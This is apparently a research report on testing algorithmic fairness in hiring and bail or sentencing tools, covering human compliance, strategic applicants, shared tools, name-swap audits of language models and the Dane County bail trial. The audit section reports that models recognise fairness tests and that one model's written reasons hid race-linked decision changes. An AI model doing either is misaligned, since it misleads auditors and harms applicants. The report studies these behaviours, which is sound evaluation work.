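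In hiring, the cutoff often depends on how many people apply. Suppose a vendor tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 600 men and 540 women score at least 5 out of 10. The impact ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. But an employer with hundreds of applicants for one job may interview only people who score at least 9. If 100 of the men and 60 of the women in the test scored that high, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.6. A small difference between two groups' average scores often produces a much lower impact ratio when the cutoff is high.

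### How judges and recruiters respond

Suppose a sentencing tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants and recommends 500 people in each group for diversion from jail. The ratio of the two groups' recommendation rates is 1.0, a perfect result in any pre-release test of equal recommendations. Judges then divert 60% of the people recommended in the first group and 40% of those recommended in the second, and divert nobody else.

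| | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Recommended for diversion | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Share of recommendations that judges follow | 60% | 40% | |
| Diverted | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |

Improving the software would not have revealed this, because it treated the two groups the same. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that unless the human strictly follows the tool, fairness in its output need not carry over to the decisions. The ratio of 0.67 also doesn't show that the tool did harm. If the same judges diverted 250 people from one group and 125 from the other before they had the tool, the ratio has risen from 0.5 and both groups are better off.

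In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) ask whether a designer could guard against uneven compliance in advance. They model a judge who, for each type of defendant, either adopts the tool's decision or decides as she would have without it. The designer can estimate her old habits from past cases, but not her pattern of compliance, because that doesn't exist until she has the tool.

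Their solution is easiest to see with one type of defendant. Suppose a judge without a tool diverts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A tool that recommends diverting 60% of each group is fair by itself, but if she follows it only for group A, the gap grows to 30 points. A tool that recommends diverting 40% of each group is safer, because the gap shrinks to 10 points whether she follows it only for group A (40% and 30%) or only for group B (50% and 40%). In general, the recommended rates for every type of defendant must lie between the judge's existing rates for the two groups, and the gap in the recommendations must not be wider than hers.

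Ge and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to build a tool that is fair by itself, safe against uneven compliance and more accurate than the judge. If the judge is already perfectly fair, the only safe tool is one that copies her. In simulations with Virginia sentencing data, their approach did well across 170 judges with very different habits. But the theory assumes that a judge who rejects the tool's advice falls back on her old practice, so it doesn't cover a judge who becomes harsher than before because a high score frightened her.

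Information that a designer removes to make a tool fairer can also matter to the person reading the score. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision-maker who initially believes that two groups differ more than they do. For example, a recruiter might expect men to average 75 on a skills test and women 65, when both in fact average 70. If a tool ignores sex and reports only an average of 70, this matches her own overall average, so she learns nothing and keeps her ten-point gap. If the tool instead reports an average of 70 for each group, she has evidence that her expectations are wrong. Giving that evidence half the weight changes her estimates to 72.5 and 67.5, which halves the gap.

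Leaving out sex would reduce the disparity if the software made the decision by itself, but can increase it when a biased human decides using the software's output. Gillis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a lab experiment where people estimated strangers' maths scores using an average for similar test-takers. Participants whose average ignored gender rated women below men, although the women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference nearly disappeared. The cause seems to have been less direct than in the model, because participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores among women and men rather than simply marking women down.

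People can also ignore a tool's advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely disregarded software recommendations about which employment programme would most help each jobseeker.

### Changes in the people judged

A backtest uses applications that people wrote before the tool existed. Once applicants know or guess what the software rewards, they write for it.

Suppose a tool favours résumés that repeat the wording of the job advertisement. In a file of 1,000 old applications, 200 repeat it, and 120 of those applicants (60%) are qualified. Of the other 800, only 80 (10%) are. The wording seems to predict qualification well, probably because careful applicants read the advertisement closely. After the tool is released, applicants learn what it favours, and half of those 800 add the wording, including half of the qualified ones. Now 600 résumés have it, and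 160 of those applicants (27%) are qualified. The tool and the applicants' qualifications haven't changed, but the wording has become a much weaker sign that an applicant is qualified.

The change is also unfair, which an accuracy figure wouldn't show. Of the 80 qualified people who hadn't used the wording, 40 learned to and 40 didn't, because of differences in advice rather than ability. Some theorists model applicants as perfectly rational players who always adapt. Liu and colleagues caution that making this behaviour the standard can reinforce inequality, presumably because people who didn't adapt then look as if they chose to lose. Adapting can also backfire, because some recruiters now distrust a résumé that fits the advertisement too well.

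Defendants have less room to adapt to a risk score, since they can't change their age or past convictions. But the score can change the outcome it predicts. If a court sends people with high scores to a treatment programme that works, the score will seem to have exaggerated their risk. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists shifts in the data and changes in behaviour among the reasons testing before release can't fully predict how a system will act, and argues for audits throughout the system's life.

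### One tool, many employers

A rejection does less damage if the next employer might decide differently. When many employers screen with the same software, which is sometimes called algorithmic monoculture, an applicant rejected by one may also be rejected by the next.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer interviews 20% of them. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.8^10, or 10.7%, so about 107 people get no interview and 893 get at least one. If all ten employers use one tool with the same settings, they pick the same 200 people, and the other 800 get no interview. In both cases the employers hold 2,000 interviews in total and each has a selection rate of 20%, so testing one employer at a time would give identical results.

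Applicants who can't do the job should expect repeated rejection, but a shared hiring tool can also repeatedly reject applicants who can. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three wrongly reject one qualified applicant in 1,000. If the errors come from a shared tool that misreads a certain résumé layout, all three wrongly reject the same one in ten.

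Sharing a tool also keeps the gap between groups from narrowing as people apply to more employers. Say each employer interviews 20% of men and 16% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. If ten employers decide independently, 89% of men and 83% of women who apply to all ten get at least one interview, and the ratio rises to 0.92. If all ten share a tool that gives each applicant the same result every time, the ratio stays at 0.8.

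Real job markets fall somewhere between these extremes. Employers agreed about applicants long before they had software, because most of them like the same degrees and dislike the same gaps in employment. Two customers of one vendor may use different filters for different jobs. But employers who buy from different vendors may unknowingly get similar results if both products run on the same language model. Measuring how often the same person is turned away everywhere requires recruitment records.

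Only one court sentences a defendant for a given crime, so the closest equivalent in criminal justice is the use of one tool at several stages. Broward County's COMPAS files included scores from parole and probation as well as bail. A wrongly recorded conviction could count against the same person at each stage.

### What better tests can reach

Vendors could fairly reply that careful testing before release covers some of the five mechanisms better than critics admit. The cutoff is the easiest to cover, because a vendor can report selection rates and error rates at every possible cutoff, and the deployer can look up the rates for the one it plans to use. This takes almost no extra work, so vendors have little excuse for reporting only a single headline ratio.

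Analysts can partly address the problem of selective labels. They can publish the whole range of results that the records allow, as in the bail example, instead of a single figure. D'Amour explains how outcomes from a stricter and a more lenient decision process can narrow that range if cases were assigned to the two at random. Liu and colleagues add that a finding is more credible if it holds for several outcomes, such as rearrest and missed court dates. Some uncertainty will remain about people whom nobody released.

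Tests before release can explore how people might respond to a tool, but they can't measure how they will. A vendor can simulate judges who follow 40% or 60% of recommendations, or ask recruiters to rank invented applicants, but it has to guess which simulation resembles the deployer's staff. Many simulations have assumed that people always follow the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite one which suggested that letting an algorithm decide on pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. They suspect that such work overstates judges' errors. A judge who is lenient to a 19-year-old may know that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame because of his age. In Virginia, judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the sentencing tool recommended for diversion, and Stevenson and Doleac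 thought the results there would have been hard to predict by simulation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) proposes the better method, which is to randomise which real cases come with advice. This also avoids much of the selective-labels problem. Imagine 500 bail cases with advice and 500 without, in which judges release 350 people from each set. Because the cases were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each set would miss court if released. If 60 of the released people miss court in the set with advice and 70 in the other, then judges with advice must have detained about ten more of the people who would have missed court, and about ten fewer of those who would have come back. We can work this out without identifying those people. But the judges are deciding real cases, so by Rao and colleagues' definition the tool is already in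 partial operation and the trial counts as monitoring.

How applicants will adapt to a tool is harder to test. A vendor can rewrite old résumés to suit its own tool and measure how much the scores change, which shows how easy the tool is to game. But it can't find out how many applicants will game it, or which ones.

Tests before release mostly can't measure the effects of many employers sharing a tool, because those effects depend on who uses it. A vendor could run one set of résumés through all its customers' settings and count the people whom every customer would reject, but it doesn't know what its competitors' customers do or where each applicant applies. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests of a model's abilities can't really assess harms to a whole society, and that regulators should be able to see which models each sector uses. Without such a record, an employer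 can't tell whether other companies using the same software have also rejected an applicant.

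## Tests of the tool on its own

Researchers can study a tool's output without involving a recruiter or judge by running the tool on cases they choose. To test hiring tools, they give a language model résumés that are identical except for a detail that suggests the applicant's sex or race, and compare its answers. To test court tools, they compute risk scores for people who left custody years ago and check who reoffended.

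### Identical résumés, different names

The résumé experiment began as a test of human employers. Researchers send real employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name, and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team sent over 83,000 applications and found that employers contacted candidates with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

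To test a language model, a researcher makes copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, asks the model the same question about each copy, and compares the answers. Because only the name differs, it must have caused any consistent gap. The test costs little, so researchers can repeat it tens of thousands of times and run it again whenever a new model appears.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real US job advertisements, gave one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and asked the models whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, recommended interviewing only the White candidate in 953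 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

All 13 later models instead favoured Black names, nine of them significantly, and the largest gap was 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence about the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in their sample from before 2024.

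Other experiments have mostly found an advantage for women. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai report that all five models they tested gave women higher scores, across about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also found an advantage for women after asking 22 models to choose between a man's CV and a woman's, then swapping the names and asking again. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found large gaps in favour of women and Black candidates. But when Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, the estimates were higher for men. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models and found no group difference that was statistically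 significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Study | Models | What the model had to do | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | Say yes or no to a phone interview | From 2.1 points for White names to 3.0 points for Black names |
| VoxDev | 5 | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Women about 0.45 points higher (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
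| Karvonen and Marks | Several, commercial and open | Say yes or no to an interview, given company details | Up to 12 points for Black and female candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | Estimate a salary | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | Rate, decide or rank | None after correction |

Most of these gaps are small, but a cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a difference in who advances. In the VoxDev account, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.3 points below white men and Black women 0.4 points above them, on a 100-point scale. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. A Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a white man's, and a Black woman's 1.7 points higher. If white men passed at 35%, Black men would pass at 33.6% and Black women at 36.7%, an impact ratio of 0.92. That is well above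 the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, but the gap would still affect many people across a whole labour market.

### Why the results point in different directions

Three of these studies tested GPT-3.5. It favoured men by 1.9 points when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, gave women higher scores in the VoxDev study, and produced higher salary estimates for men in Keita and colleagues' experiment. The teams asked it different questions, which is a more likely explanation for the mixed results than any difference in the version they used.

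Rozado tested the same CVs in two ways, and the results show how much the form of the question can matter. When the models had to choose between two CVs, they favoured women in all 70 occupations. When they rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, the average gap between men and women was negligible, and no single model showed a significant one. A slight preference can decide a forced choice between equally good candidates, but it may be too small to change either score on a ten-point scale. An employer whose software ranks applicants against each other may therefore get a different bias from one whose software scores them individually, even if both use the same model.

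The order in which candidates were listed also affected the forced choice. The models Rozado tested picked the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a bigger effect than that of the candidates' sex. Vohra and Ravikiran also found a small advantage for first-listed candidates, at least comparable to any effect of race or sex they measured.

Results also depend on how a résumé signals group membership. Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions of candidates as well as their names. The female candidate might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male one was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the two influences, they gave 300 résumés the same descriptions in both versions. Three of four models still gave higher salaries to candidates with a man's name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did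 when acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Whether the part due to descriptions counts as bias against women depends on how often real women and men describe themselves in these ways, which the experiment didn't measure. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that gendered language in the job advertisement may also affect the direction of the bias.

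Adding realistic details to a prompt can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate. In a simple test, the four open models had racial gaps of less than about 2 points. Then they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

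The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those phrases don't seem to explain it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasons never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group, so a recruiter who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

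This makes Vohra and Ravikiran's null result hard to interpret. The models they tested are newer and may be fairer. But their prompts were minimal, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair when the prompts were simple. Neither finding gives an employer much assurance that a model will be fair when the prompt includes three paragraphs about company values.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its own earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one résumé under four names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models had also ranked all the candidates in such requests as equal, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore built a disguised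 version, in which the résumés also varied in quality. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time, and the researchers still detected no racial gap. In hiring, the disguised test was precise enough to rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. But it used only 12 base résumés, so it covers a narrow range of jobs and careers.

Even a perfect result would not show the effect of differences between real applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 5% of the men and 25% of the women have taken a career break. The tool rejects everyone with a break and passes half of the others, so 475 men and 375 women pass, an impact ratio of 0.79. A researcher who swapped the names on every résumé would find no gap, because the tool ignores names.

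### Can the model find the better candidate?

A tool that picked applicants by coin toss would pass every name test, so researchers also need to know whether a tool can recognise a good application. They rarely know whether a real applicant should be chosen. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore created résumés for which they knew which candidate was better. They had a language model write a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement. Then they removed up to three required qualifications to make a worse candidate, or added up to three preferred ones to make a better one. The nine models they tested could choose one résumé or decline to choose.

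When two résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one at least 98% of the time. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 picked the better one 83% to 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, was right 50% to 59% of the time. Small differences often decide who gets a good job, so the one-qualification test is probably more relevant.

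When most models made an error, they nearly always declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. That is reassuring if a person then looks at both résumés, but many ranking tools have to put candidates in order. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Accuracy also fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés, which were taken from an online forum and stripped of identifying details.

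Roy, Majumdar and Deb used the same approach in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit of whether models are ready for deployment. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and had four open-weight models (which anyone can download) judge them in six ways, including a yes or no, a score out of 100, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

The form of the answer also made a large difference when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from the résumés. The average score out of 100 fell in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in 13 for the fourth. The yes-or-no answers were much less sensitive. For Nemotron-3-Ultra, the share of yes answers fell in only two jobs. MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the résumé every time.

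The meaning of a score of 60 out of 100 depends on the model that gave it. The cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two others. An employer that switched models but kept its old cutoff could unintentionally change how many people it interviewed.

Order effects appeared again, but in the opposite direction from Rozado's. All four models were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. Employers can't correct for this by assuming that models generally favour the first résumé, so they would have to run each comparison in both orders.

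Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. In a parallel test with names grouped by race and ethnicity, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. Its median score for one surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A cutoff of 80 would reject the résumé at least half the time with the first set of names and pass it at least half the time with the second. The paper's introduction reports "little or no bias in any of the LLMs we tested", which understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.

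The built-in answers can also be disputed. Roy and colleagues asked specialists to compare some of the edited résumés with the originals, and the specialists disagreed with the intended order in about a fifth of their judgments. Nor can the test show whether correct rankings lead to good hires, because none of these résumés belongs to someone who took the job. Zhao and Wei caution that better results on stored data are evidence about the tested task and don't prove that hiring has improved.

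Some employers use models to summarise applications but not to choose between candidates. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models had written of résumés with different names. The facts hardly changed, but the evaluative wording varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. Individual candidates could gain or lose because of their names while the group averages stayed equal, so an audit that compared only averages would miss the effect.

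### Risk scores against old records

Researchers can test a risk score on real people and real outcomes. A *validation study* backtests the score on people released by a prison or court, using a fixed follow-up period. A *revalidation* repeats the study on a later group.

The US federal prison system uses one of the better-documented risk scores, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The First Step Act of 2018 required the prison system to adopt a risk assessment, and required the Justice Department to review the tool and publish the results every year. PATTERN scores people already serving a sentence, and a low score can help them leave prison earlier. Evidence about its accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a score works for a judge at sentencing.

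The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, which was 0.579 for Virginia's point scale. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3 of PATTERN, which means the tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender at least three times in four. Some of its advantage over Virginia's scale probably comes from the sample. Federal prisoners range from young men with long records to elderly first offenders, so they are much easier to tell apart than Virginia's low-level offenders.

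The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* looked at reoffending after one, two and three years. It also measured how much of the change in people's scores came from their current age. The tool is supposed to register progress in prison, but if a prisoner's score falls mostly because he is older, we can learn little from it about the programmes he attended. The institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* repeated the tests on people released in fiscal year 2019. Yearly checks like these can catch the gradual loss of accuracy that Moore and colleagues warn about.

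The tool has been reviewed several times, but the reviews are not fully independent. The official summary of Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn's *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (2023) describes the study as the tool's first external validation. But the National Institute of Justice also hired Labrecque and Hester as consultants for the third and fourth official reviews.

A tool can have a good AUC for every racial group without treating the groups alike. Suppose a tool estimates everybody's risk correctly, and someone then adds 10 percentage points to the estimate for everyone in one group. The order of people within that group stays the same, so its AUC doesn't change. But every estimate for the group is now too high, and some of its members will miss a low-risk cutoff they should have met.

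PATTERN seems to have a problem of this kind. A conference talk, *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (2025), concluded that the tool is accurate but that its scores "do not seem fair" judged by calibration across racial groups. The speakers built an alternative model, penalising poor calibration during fitting. This improved calibration within racial groups and slightly lowered the AUC. If this result holds up, the prison system could make the scores considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy.

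### Language models on court tasks

A language model can also replace the risk score. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2024) turned rows of data, including the COMPAS records from Broward County, into sentences and asked GPT-3.5 for a prediction. Across the paper's datasets, GPT-3.5 produced larger gaps between groups than conventional models such as random forests did. The COMPAS records have been public since 2016, so the outcomes may have been in the model's training data, which would make it look better at prediction than it is. Castleman and colleagues wrote new résumés partly to avoid this problem.

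Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave five models (the newest was GPT-4) a defendant's statement in either African American English or Standard American English. The models had to choose between conviction and acquittal and, in a separate murder case, between life imprisonment and death. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standard American English. In the murder case, they chose death for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

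The models had no evidence about the crime, so these figures don't estimate what would happen in a court that used such a model. They do show that dialect alone could change a model's answer, an effect that a test based on names might miss. A more realistic test would give a model the full facts of decided cases and compare its sentences with the judges'. Close agreement would show that the model imitates judges well, including any bias in their sentences.

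### The 2018 bail simulation

The most influential test of a court algorithm measured its accuracy and also tried to predict the effect of using it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City bail records from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court if released. They then simulated a policy that released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until it had released as many people as the judges had.

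"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm's risk predictions to decide which defendants to release before trial would cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without raising crime. In the main New York results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under state law. People who repeat these figures often leave out that definition.

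Selective labels were a problem here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed. For the headline figure, the researchers assumed, as is usual, that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They checked their approach by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since the courts assigned cases more or less at random.

An invented example shows how that check works. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar set of 100 releases 80, and 14 miss court. The algorithm jails the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 people.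 But it can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did.

The simulation is careful about missing outcomes, and it makes a good case that judges misjudge risk. The predicted fall in crime needs several further assumptions:

- Judges follow the ranking in every case, releasing everyone below the cutoff and jailing everyone above it.
- Jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, apart from whatever allowance the researchers make for facts that only the judge saw.
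- Missed court dates are the right thing to minimise, and a judge who releases a risky defendant for another reason, such as his family's dependence on him, has made a mistake.
- Defendants, police and prosecutors behave as they did before the algorithm arrived.

The assumption that judges always follow the algorithm matters most. If they followed it in a random 40% of cases and otherwise decided as before, the predicted 24.7% fall in crime would shrink to about 10%. If they followed it only when it agreed with what they already meant to do, crime wouldn't fall at all.

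## Randomised experiments with people who decide with AI advice

In a simulation, researchers have to assume how closely judges follow an algorithm, but in an experiment they can measure it by randomly choosing which cases come with advice. Some of these experiments use invented or old cases, so nobody goes to jail or gets a job because of the answers. These experiments are cheap, and researchers can change one detail at a time. Others are field trials, in which judges and recruiters make decisions about real people.

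### An invented defendant, rich or poor

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was relatively poor in two versions and relatively affluent in the other two, and one version of each included information from a risk assessment. Nothing else in the file changed, so both defendants had the same risk score. These are the probabilities that a judge chose jail or prison, as given in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*:

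| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were about 14 percentage points more lenient to the poorer defendant without the risk information, and about 17 points harsher to him with it. Skeem and colleagues suggest that a judge may blame a poor man less for his crime, because he had fewer chances in life, but also expect him to commit more crimes in future. Risk information may turn the judge's attention from his blame to his future crimes.

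The information raised one defendant's chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points and lowered the other's by 15, so the average across the two hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%. An evaluation that only counted how many people went to jail would have found no effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only about 85 judges for each version. By a rough calculation, the total swing of 30 points could be anything from 10 to 50. Skeem and colleagues also chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and irrelevant facts are most likely to sway the decision in such cases. They expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

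### Lay people who predict reoffending

Judges are hard to recruit, so many experiments use members of the public and ask them to make a prediction instead of passing sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) summarises a well-known 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk and a control group did not. Those who saw it predicted more accurately than the control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

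The advice lowered the false positive rate for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants it affected the two groups differently. This is the kind of uneven response that Ge and colleagues warn about in their theory.

In another 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. The advice could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, if every change had corrected an error.

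Small choices in the design of such experiments can change the result. In one influential comparison of people with COMPAS, lay participants predicted reoffending about as well as the software. But the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right, and judges don't get such immediate feedback. In later experiments without the feedback, people did considerably worse. Participants also usually see only a short list of relevant facts, the same ones the algorithm uses, while a judge has to sort through useful and distracting information from a police report, two lawyers and a defendant.

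### People who screen applicants

Wilson and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on hiring in 2025, in which people assessed job applicants with the help of AI recommendations, some of them biased. The recommendations influenced whom they chose. Employers who rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's bias may therefore find that the reviewer adopts it instead. Surati and colleagues point out that no human resources professionals took part and that the experiment tested recommendations in isolation from the rest of the recruitment process. Professional recruiters might be better at resisting bad recommendations, or worse because they have hundreds of applications to get through.

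Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI that helped recruiters. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), the more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters with higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people no longer paying attention when the tool seems good enough to do the work, which he compares to falling asleep at the wheel.

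A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool classifies 75 of 100 résumés correctly. A recruiter who doubts it reads every résumé, corrects 15 of its 25 mistakes and reverses 3 of its correct answers, so 87 decisions are right. A second tool classifies 85 correctly, but the recruiter only skims the résumés and corrects one mistake, so 86 decisions are right. A vendor that tested both tools without a recruiter would report accuracies of 75% and 85%, and an employer would naturally buy the second.

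Kaya and Bogers also describe an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI. But recruiters who doubt a tool may still skim when the list is long. The specialist with the screening agent, whom Surati and colleagues interviewed, would probably not notice if the agent began to make more mistakes.

### The Dane County bail trial

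From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, let chance decide which real bail hearings would include a risk score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call it the first randomised trial of a modern risk score's effect on judges' decisions. (An experiment in Philadelphia in 1981–82 had tested a bail guideline.)

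The score was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a point scale based on age and eight or so facts about a person's charges and criminal record. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of a violent crime is high. A formula that reflects local policy then turns these into a recommendation. The main choice in Dane County was between a *signature bond*, a written promise to return to court, and *cash bail*, which the person has to deposit before release.

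Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order of arrival, and prosecutors couldn't influence them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest so that one hearing couldn't affect the next. The simplest way to estimate the score's effect is to compare the two halves, and their counts give these rates:

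| | Judge had no score (943 cases) | Judge had the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail below $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

None of these differences is large enough to distinguish from chance, but the data do rule out a very large benefit. By a rough calculation, the score's true effect on missed court dates lies between a fall of about 4 percentage points and a rise of about 5. The New York simulation predicted a cut of up to 24.7%, which in Dane County would have been a fall of about 7 points, outside that range. If judges follow the algorithm in 40% of cases, the simulation implies a cut of roughly 10%, or 3 points in Dane County, which these data can't exclude. The comparison is loose because New York's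 algorithm was much more elaborate than the PSA.

Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment with the poorer and richer defendants. The Dane County results may show the same pattern. With the score, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence on sex only suggestive, and the sample included just 400 women. They found no substantial effect of the score on the judge's existing bias against non-white men.

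They also examined whether the score changed decisions for the right people. They used *principal stratification*, which groups people by how they would behave under each possible decision. Some arrestees would commit no new crime whatever the judge decided. Some would commit one even after paying cash bail. A third group would commit one if released on a signature bond, but not if the judge set cash bail. A useful score would lead the judge to set cash bail for this third group and release the first group without it.

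Nobody can see which group a person belongs to, so Imai and colleagues estimated the groups' sizes by comparing people who had similar records but received different decisions. This works only if the judge wasn't also acting on unrecorded facts about each person's risk. That assumption is doubtful because the judge read the police account and heard the lawyers, so the researchers calculated how much their results would change if it were wrong.

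### Whether the score improved bail decisions

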